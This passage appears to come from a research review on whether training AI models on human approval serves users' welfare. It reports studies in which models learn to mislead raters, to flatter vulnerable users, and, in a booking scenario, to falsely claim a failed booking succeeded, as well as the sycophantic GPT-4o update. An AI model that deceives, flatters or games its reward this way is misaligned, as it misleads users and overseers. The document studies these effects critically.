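A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, and would have slightly preferred the one that left people worse off. The immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the other one.

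Real people tested these chatbots, but a language model supplied all the judgements used in training. To check whether the model could stand in for people, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten majority votes are a limited check on thousands of comparisons, and they hide disagreement within each group.

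The models are also small by current standards, and the set-up is unusually favourable to deception. Customers could not check a claim before buying, and the training rewarded only their satisfaction. The researchers told participants what to want, so a single fact about the product determined whether the purchase had gone well. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial assistant trained on many signals at once.

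### Stronger optimisation of a mistaken preference

In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred reply A, which warmly encouraged the accountant to resign, over reply B, which asked how long her savings would last. Suppose the majority is wrong, and A is worth −1 to her while B is worth +1. The next table shows the exact RLHF solution for a starting model that gives each reply half the time. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

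| | Share of A | Average predicted reward | Average benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.42 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 70% | 0.59 | −0.40 |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 0.72 | −0.69 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.85 | nearly −1 |

As the developer optimises harder, the training figures improve but the user fares worse. If the starting model gave A 1% of the time, the average benefit would start at 0.98. It would still be 0.90 at β = 0.5, but would fall to −0.96 at β = 0.1.

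More comparisons from the same raters would not help, because the reward model in this example already matches their preferences exactly. Real reward models also introduce errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy exploits these errors.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced human raters, whose judgements would have been too expensive, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The paper called this model's scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The paper then optimised policies against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

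With both methods the smaller model's score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend partly on the size of the reward model. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. When either curve returns to zero, the policy is no better by the gold standard than it was before optimisation, although its training score is far higher. The researchers chose the first formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000.

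Larger reward models and more data generally gave a higher gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training early, because it did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

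Random error explains part of the gap. If a reward model's score is the true score plus noise, choosing the highest scores also favours responses whose scores the noise has raised. When the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent gain is real. The true score would still rise as the apparent gain grew, so simple noise can't make the gold reward fall. Either the errors didn't fit these assumptions or something else also contributed.

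The same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never identified an explicit law for the effect of preference dataset size, which a developer would need to know before paying for more data.

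The gold reward is itself a model of contractors' preferences, so a policy that reaches its peak has won as much approval as it can but does not necessarily help people as much as it could. In the accountant's example, average benefit falls from the start of training. Stopping early would limit the harm, but no amount of this training would leave her better off.

### Do raters prefer flattery?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often people prefer the wrong reply. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants for sycophancy: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested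 a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

They then examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had used to train models to be helpful. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also rewarded truthfulness.

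In a further experiment, researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. Some replies persuasively agreed with the user, and others corrected the mistake. The persuasive falsehood scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

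The crowdworkers had not written the questions, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. They had no internet access, and they could not tell which reply was right when the subject was difficult. The test was severe, though, because the researchers had chosen each flattering reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Sharma and colleagues also found that human feedback was not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. Using the same reward model to choose among many replies reduced two kinds, but less truthful replies were still selected more often than when the reward model was prompted to value truth.

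*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than this earlier work might lead one to expect. The researchers examined three datasets of human comparisons and separated agreement that the user's claim deserved from agreement that it did not. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values.

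Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was right, such as when the user made an accurate factual claim. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset. In Community Alignment, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The result evidently depends on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them to do.

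Even a weak preference can do harm, however. Anthropic's figures amount to about 55% against 45% if ties are split evenly. If two replies differed only in how agreeable they were, the exact RLHF solution at β = 0.1 would raise the more agreeable one from half of all replies to 88%. In real data many other features compete with agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy would result. They warn that a model trained mostly on valid claims may learn that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with invalid ones too.

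### Convincing errors and vulnerable users

If raters can't always recognise a correct answer, training might teach a model to seem correct rather than be correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People checked the models' outputs from before and after RLHF. The 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to check each answer, and the ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

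After training, people's approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

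These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question whether the original study showed a model responding to that incentive under ordinary RLHF.

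Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier demonstrated the incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly let it hold conversations, collected the feedback and trained it again.

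In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another scenario, users talk to the assistant as they might to a therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some approve of replies that encourage them to give in. The assistant learned to encourage those users even when they made up only 2% of users, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice.

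Even a majority that large does not prevent training from rewarding flattery of vulnerable users. It would if everyone wrote the same message, because the policy would then have to give everyone the same reply. But the policy bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a flattering reply to a vulnerable user earns more reward than an unflattering one. Training therefore rewards the policy for distinguishing vulnerable users from the rest.

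This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to stop the harmful replies. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the damage in some scenarios, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead became better at talking people out of travelling.

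Every user in this study was a language model acting on instructions, so the results don't establish how many real people reward harmful replies. The text describing vulnerable users also often said they were gullible or dependent, although the effect persisted without this hint. Williams and colleagues argued that a small minority of such people would be enough to produce the effect. They cited Wen and colleagues' work with real people as support, but Carroll's later criticism weakens that evidence. Williams and colleagues also noted that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about which annotator will judge its reply.

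### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem soon occurred in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the assistant supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the assistant's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

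In a short first explanation on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came three days later and was more specific. It describes training with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As well as flattering users, the assistant validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

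OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. None of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

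The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The new reward signal used much of the same kind of evidence, so the trial was poorly suited to showing that users liked something that was bad for them. Testing a policy on the proxy used to train it can show that optimisation worked, but not that the proxy was a good one.

This is the best-documented case in a widely used assistant, but the explanation comes from OpenAI itself. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal from user ratings. The episode therefore supports the idea that user ratings can make a system sycophantic, but it does not show how much they contributed. The system was trained on a mix of rewards, and another reward had limited the sycophancy until the balance changed. OpenAI has since said that it will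 treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested are several generations old, and companies have since changed much about how they train and check their models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy in 14 models from five companies, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o.

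Researchers wrote 3,298 messages as invented users, each making a claim that might deserve a challenge. A language model then judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On samples that people had also labelled, its judgments matched theirs about 92% of the time.

The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. On average, it was 34.2% with users who seemed unwilling to hear another view and 14.0% with the most open-minded users, although closed-minded users presumably need correction most.

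Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

These rates come from messages designed to provoke sycophancy, so they are not estimates of how often it happens in everyday use. They also don't show what causes it, because the researchers tested finished models rather than comparing versions trained with and without human feedback. But some models had rates close to zero. If developers still rely mainly on human feedback to make assistants helpful, as the second *International AI Safety Report* found, this suggests that sycophancy on tests like this one can be avoided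 without giving up feedback. A low rate does not rule out the targeted sycophancy that Williams and colleagues produced, which standard tests missed.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and marked down replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the scores of a judge that followed such criteria. They first tested 20 values that they had picked because a judge seemed likely to link them with agreement. For all 20, stressing the value led to more inappropriate agreement than stressing its opposite, though the average difference was only about 3 percentage points. With 20 values chosen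 at random, the effect went in both directions.

### Is the fault in the timing?

Defenders of human feedback can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the problem is when developers ask for feedback and what raters know at that point. The shopping experiment supports this argument. Both chatbots learned from judgements by the same simulated rater, and giving that rater information about the outcome turned a loss for the customer into a gain. Immediate satisfaction among the human participants barely fell.

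Optimisation would then help people. If the raters in the accountant's example learned how things turned out and only 30% still preferred reply A, a model trained at β = 0.5 would give A about 16% of the time, and her average benefit would be +0.69 instead of −0.69.

Developers would not necessarily have to wait a year for each rating, because they could simulate the outcomes, as Liang and colleagues do. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When they replaced the large model of the world with the small chatbot's own model, true utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Even a poor simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as the chatbot's words can't change the outcome the rater sees for a given purchase.

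The rater still needs to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two policies after *N* steps of hindsight is at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, total utility can't exceed 10, and the error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but is below 0.05 after 50. Feedback can come after the action and still be too early. In one of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, which they admit is unrealistic, simulated users who tried something harmful enjoyed it at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to encourage them.

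Raters also need to know about the options they didn't take. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model on its list also had adjustable racks. The customer got what she asked for but paid $180 more than necessary. A rater who learned only about the $950 model would have had no reason to complain. Likewise, if the accountant stays in her job and is fairly content a year later, she can't tell whether she would have been happier elsewhere.

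The defenders are largely right about purchases like these, since a few more facts about the products would correct the rater's judgement. Their argument is weaker when people want agreement for its own sake. A user who asks an assistant to confirm that a quarrel was entirely his sister's fault may already know everything relevant, and may be just as pleased with the flattering answer a year later.

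The definitions of foresight and hindsight value also treat a person's preferences as fixed. Over a year of conversations, an assistant that keeps encouraging the accountant to resign may change what she wants from work, and her later rating will reflect the new preferences. Showing her more of the consequences does not settle whether to judge the advice by her old preferences or her new ones.

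## Are people better off for using systems trained on approval?

Ratings show whether people liked an assistant's advice. To find out whether the advice helped them, researchers have to measure how they fare afterwards and compare them with people who got something else. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind, which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents.

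### A 20-minute conversation

Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed hobbies or interests. The eight advice groups differed in the model's instructions, which could stress safety or concrete steps, and in whether the model had access to the participant's personal details.

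Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants returned for the last round. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including standard ones for depression and anxiety, into a single well-being score.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobbies group, who also received advice because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions whatever the subject. People followed advice about their careers less often (64.8%) than advice about their health (73.0%). The stakes made little difference, and more than 60% followed the advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences.

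Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the hobbies group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, and its interval included zero. Many people reported that GPT-4o's advice had changed what they did, but the advice groups were not measurably better off than the hobbies group. Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened, and found about 6–8% in every group.

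At the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who ignored it. The difference between followers and non-followers was larger in the hobbies group, at 0.17, so the 0.11 difference does not show that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are about.

The trial's main weakness is that every participant talked to GPT-4o. It compares two subjects of conversation, so it can't show how GPT-4o compares with a friend, a professional or no advice at all. Well-being did return to roughly its starting level in both groups, which makes a large lasting effect in either direction unlikely. The researchers also used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies, and 22 participants would have seen at least one without it. The effects of a single conversation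 are also weak evidence about people who confide in an assistant every night.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An average that shows no change could result from good and bad advice cancelling out, so it helps to vary the advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

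The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, so the 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio.

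Reddit votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, but the result also held when measured against the judgements of online crowdworkers. Several of the models are now old, which is a bigger reason for caution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested newer models and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from almost zero to nearly half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The researchers also varied the tone of the reply in the first experiment and told participants in the second that it came from either a person or an AI system. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight turns.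 The table shows how much the affirming reply changed people's answers, compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
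| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real disputes, where willingness to apologise or make amends fell by about 10%. Participants with an imagined dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read the affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI system, but they were no less influenced by it.

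These experiments measured participants' intentions straight after a conversation. Nobody checked whether participants later made up with their friends or were happier for it. The experiments also used a model that disapproved of the user as the comparison, because test readers often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Readers had agreed that the user was in the wrong in the forum disputes, but there was no such verdict for the real disputes, so some participants who refused to apologise may have had good reason.

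A system's replies can also affect the welfare of people other than the user. If a reply talks a user out of apologising to his sister, she doesn't get the apology and has no chance to rate the reply.

### Preference for the worse adviser

A developer who trained on the ratings in these experiments would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction. They add that companies have little reason to curb this, since affirmation also brings users back.

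Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested the preference more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed the user's views, a neutral one, and one that raised objections. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that it gave the most useful advice.

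Suppose that the other two versions split the remaining choices equally, and that a developer trained a model on all the choices, starting from equal use of the three styles. The exact RLHF solution would then use the sycophantic style in 55% of conversations at β = 1, 74% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Almost half the participants preferred another style, but under strong optimisation (low β) they would hardly ever get it. Real developers combine many reward signals, so these figures illustrate the pressure from one signal and are not a prediction.

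People may also misjudge advisers who don't flatter them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people each played an invented investor, such as a cautious man who wants regular dividends. They discussed companies one at a time with an AI adviser and rated how well each would suit the investor. A financial expert had already scored every company against the investor's needs, as a standard for judging these ratings.

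Participants were more satisfied with an adviser that had an extroverted persona, and reported more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The sample is small, and people might have been more careful with their own money. But the setting resembles cases where ratings are least reliable because users don't know enough to judge the advice they ask for.

Ratings from everyday use fit the same pattern, with one exception. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average where users appeared to have actually formed distorted beliefs, but substantially below average where the distortion had reached their value judgements or actions.

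This looks like the difference between immediate and hindsight feedback. Someone who has acted on bad advice may know that it went wrong, while someone who still believes a falsehood sees no reason to complain. The data can't confirm this explanation, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers picked topics where the user might be making a mistake and where uncritical support could do harm.

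This trial is more informative about flattery than a comparison with criticism would be, because it compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral version. People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.20). They spent no less time with others, but they came closer to treating the assistant as the equal of friends and family when they wanted personal advice, narrowing the gap by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.19).

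The researchers suggest that people judge their friends more harshly once they are used to being understood without effort. In support of this, they found that satisfaction was lower among participants who felt almost as understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. This is a correlation within the trial, and other differences between participants could explain it. The drop in satisfaction also came from an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance.

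The sycophantic version did no detectable damage on other measures. Its users showed the same intellectual humility as the neutral group and felt about as well understood by others. The three styles did not differ in their effect on affective well-being (roughly, how good or bad people feel). Whether the sycophantic version left its users worse off therefore depends partly on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would find no lasting change in mood and might count the pleasanter conversations in its favour. A list theorist who includes friendship would be more concerned, although participants saw their friends as often as before.

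*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

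The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they used ChatGPT. That adjustment is risky because the voices led people to use it for longer (5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). A later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

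Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, but this is only a correlation. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone may well use a chatbot more when their month is going badly. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using it at all did any good or harm.

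Memory and personal data could strengthen such effects by letting an assistant tailor what it tells the user. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The model had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

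Personalisation had less effect than repeated use. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation increased that closeness or made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People with a personalised model were at first less receptive to its advice than people without one (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41), although the gap later narrowed for those with a questionnaire profile.

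More worryingly, after five days, participants whose model had memory or no personal information felt less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice. The questionnaire group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a model working from a stored profile seems more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend, but this explanation is untested. Every group talked to a model, so the fall could have causes other than the conversations, such as participants being asked about their relationships for five days.

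### Evidence of benefit

People who judge AI advice given to others can be quite impressed by it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the comment with the most votes, another high-ranking comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others experienced in giving advice then rated the replies without knowing where they came from.

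These raters ranked both models above the top-voted human comment. The gap grew when they considered which reply would do the most good in the long run. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

This evidence is stronger than a user's thumbs-up in two respects. The raters had not written the posts, so the models could not win them over with flattery, and when they judged long-term benefit, they were forecasting welfare. But the study did not test those forecasts, since none of the people who wrote the posts tried the models' advice as part of it. The competing human advice also came from strangers on a forum, not professionals.

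The favourable rankings are compatible with the UK trial, which found no improvement in well-being. Advice can be clear, kind and better than a stranger's without improving someone's well-being, because a job or a marriage rarely improves much within three weeks of one conversation. Only a longer trial could show whether good advice improves well-being slowly or not at all.

Support in the moment also has some value. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version of GPT-4o. Those with the sycophantic version felt they had received more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73), though no more useful information. For someone who has nobody else to talk to, this support may matter more than coming to expect slightly more of friends.

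Developers have also built tools specifically for mental health, and researchers have tested them against depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Luettgau and colleagues write that researchers do not yet agree on how well these tools work in the long term, though studies of single conversations with AI often find a brief lift in well-being. They caution that their own results, from an ordinary model with a prompt, may not apply to systems designed for mental health. Likewise, success with a specialised tool would be weak evidence that people benefit from a general assistant trained largely to please them.

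### The product and the training method

Most of these results concern GPT-4o, and users' approval was only one part of its training. The UK trial tested the finished model, so any part of that training could explain why participants were no better off for its advice, as could the model's limited knowledge of their lives.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of training on approval either. The researchers gave the same model different instructions for each style and removed affirming language from the neutral version's replies. This is a good way to measure how sycophancy affects people, because little else varies, but the results would be the same if the sycophancy had come from imitating flattering text on the internet.

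To blame RLHF for the harm, one also has to show that training on approval makes assistants more sycophantic than they would otherwise be. Neither the tests of Claude 2 nor OpenAI's account of its withdrawn update shows this, because the sycophancy in both cases could have had other causes.

Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight feedback in a simulated shop, a rare case where real people used chatbots that differed in their training. The test lasted for only one purchase. A more decisive trial would train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight feedback, then randomly assign people to one of the copies or to no assistant. The researchers would follow them for a year, long enough for someone like the accountant to leave her job and find out whether her savings last.

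## How can human welfare be written as an objective?

A developer who wants to train a system on human welfare has to turn welfare into a number. This takes four decisions: what to measure, over what period, for whom, and how to combine different people's scores. Write *w*₁ for the first person's welfare over the chosen period, *w*₂ for the second person's, and so on. The objective is then

*W* = *F*(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ)

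where *F* is the social welfare function. All four decisions involve value judgements, and two developers who decide differently could train assistants that give the accountant opposite advice.

### What to measure

Each theory of welfare favours different measures.

| Measure | What the developer records | Theory it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How people feel when asked at random times of day | Hedonism |
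| Life satisfaction | Whether people agree that their life is going well | Desire theory, counting desires about life as a whole |
| Regret | Whether people who know the outcome wish they had chosen differently | Desire theory, counting informed desires |
| PERMA-Profiler | People's ratings of five parts of their lives, such as relationships and meaning | Objective list theory |
| Health or income | Medical or financial records | Objective list theory, though income is mostly a means to other goods |
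| Range of options | How many different futures a person could bring about | Objective list theory, if the list includes autonomy |

The Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to different statements go together, with a maximum of 1. *Parental Identity and Subjective Well-Being in Older Women* used the scale and reports that its alpha is typically between 0.79 and 0.90. A high alpha means that the statements consistently measure something, but doesn't prove that they measure welfare.

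The PERMA-Profiler is named after the five dimensions of well-being it measures: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* describes 23 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10, 15 of which cover these dimensions. *The Importance of Well-Being on Resiliency of Filipino Adults* cites alphas, which measure internal consistency, from 0.71 to 0.94 across eight studies with 31,966 people.

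Reliable questionnaires still leave out parts of well-being. *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany* compared the PERMA-Profiler with two related indices of flourishing and found that the PERMA-Profiler covered financial and material stability less well, while the indices covered engagement less well. If the accountant's savings ran out, her PERMA score might not fall until the worry had affected her mood or relationships. *Flourishing in chronic disease care* notes that the shorter, eight-item Flourishing Scale is quick to use but gives little information about which parts of a person's life have changed.

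Mood and life satisfaction can also move in opposite directions. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an athlete who feels intense discomfort in the gym but pride at a personal record. The paper adds that people get used to improvements, so a boost to someone's mood may not last.

Regret is the easiest of these measures to connect to a single piece of advice, because the question is about the decision itself. The developer can read health and income from records, so a warm tone can't raise them directly. But these records are weak evidence of whether the accountant enjoys her work or has time for her friends.

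### The range of options open to a person

A developer could also avoid judging what is good for people and try to increase what they are able to do. The usual measure is empowerment, which researchers define as the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; future states)

The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures she can bring about. With four possible futures, the accountant has 2 bits of empowerment. If a new qualification gives her four more, she has 3 bits.

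*AvE* (2020) applied this idea to machines that assist people and let the designer choose the time horizon. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measured how much information a person's actions carry about future states while a robot is helping. It trained the robot to help the person reach situations in which they would have more influence later. Neither method requires the machine to work out what the person wants.

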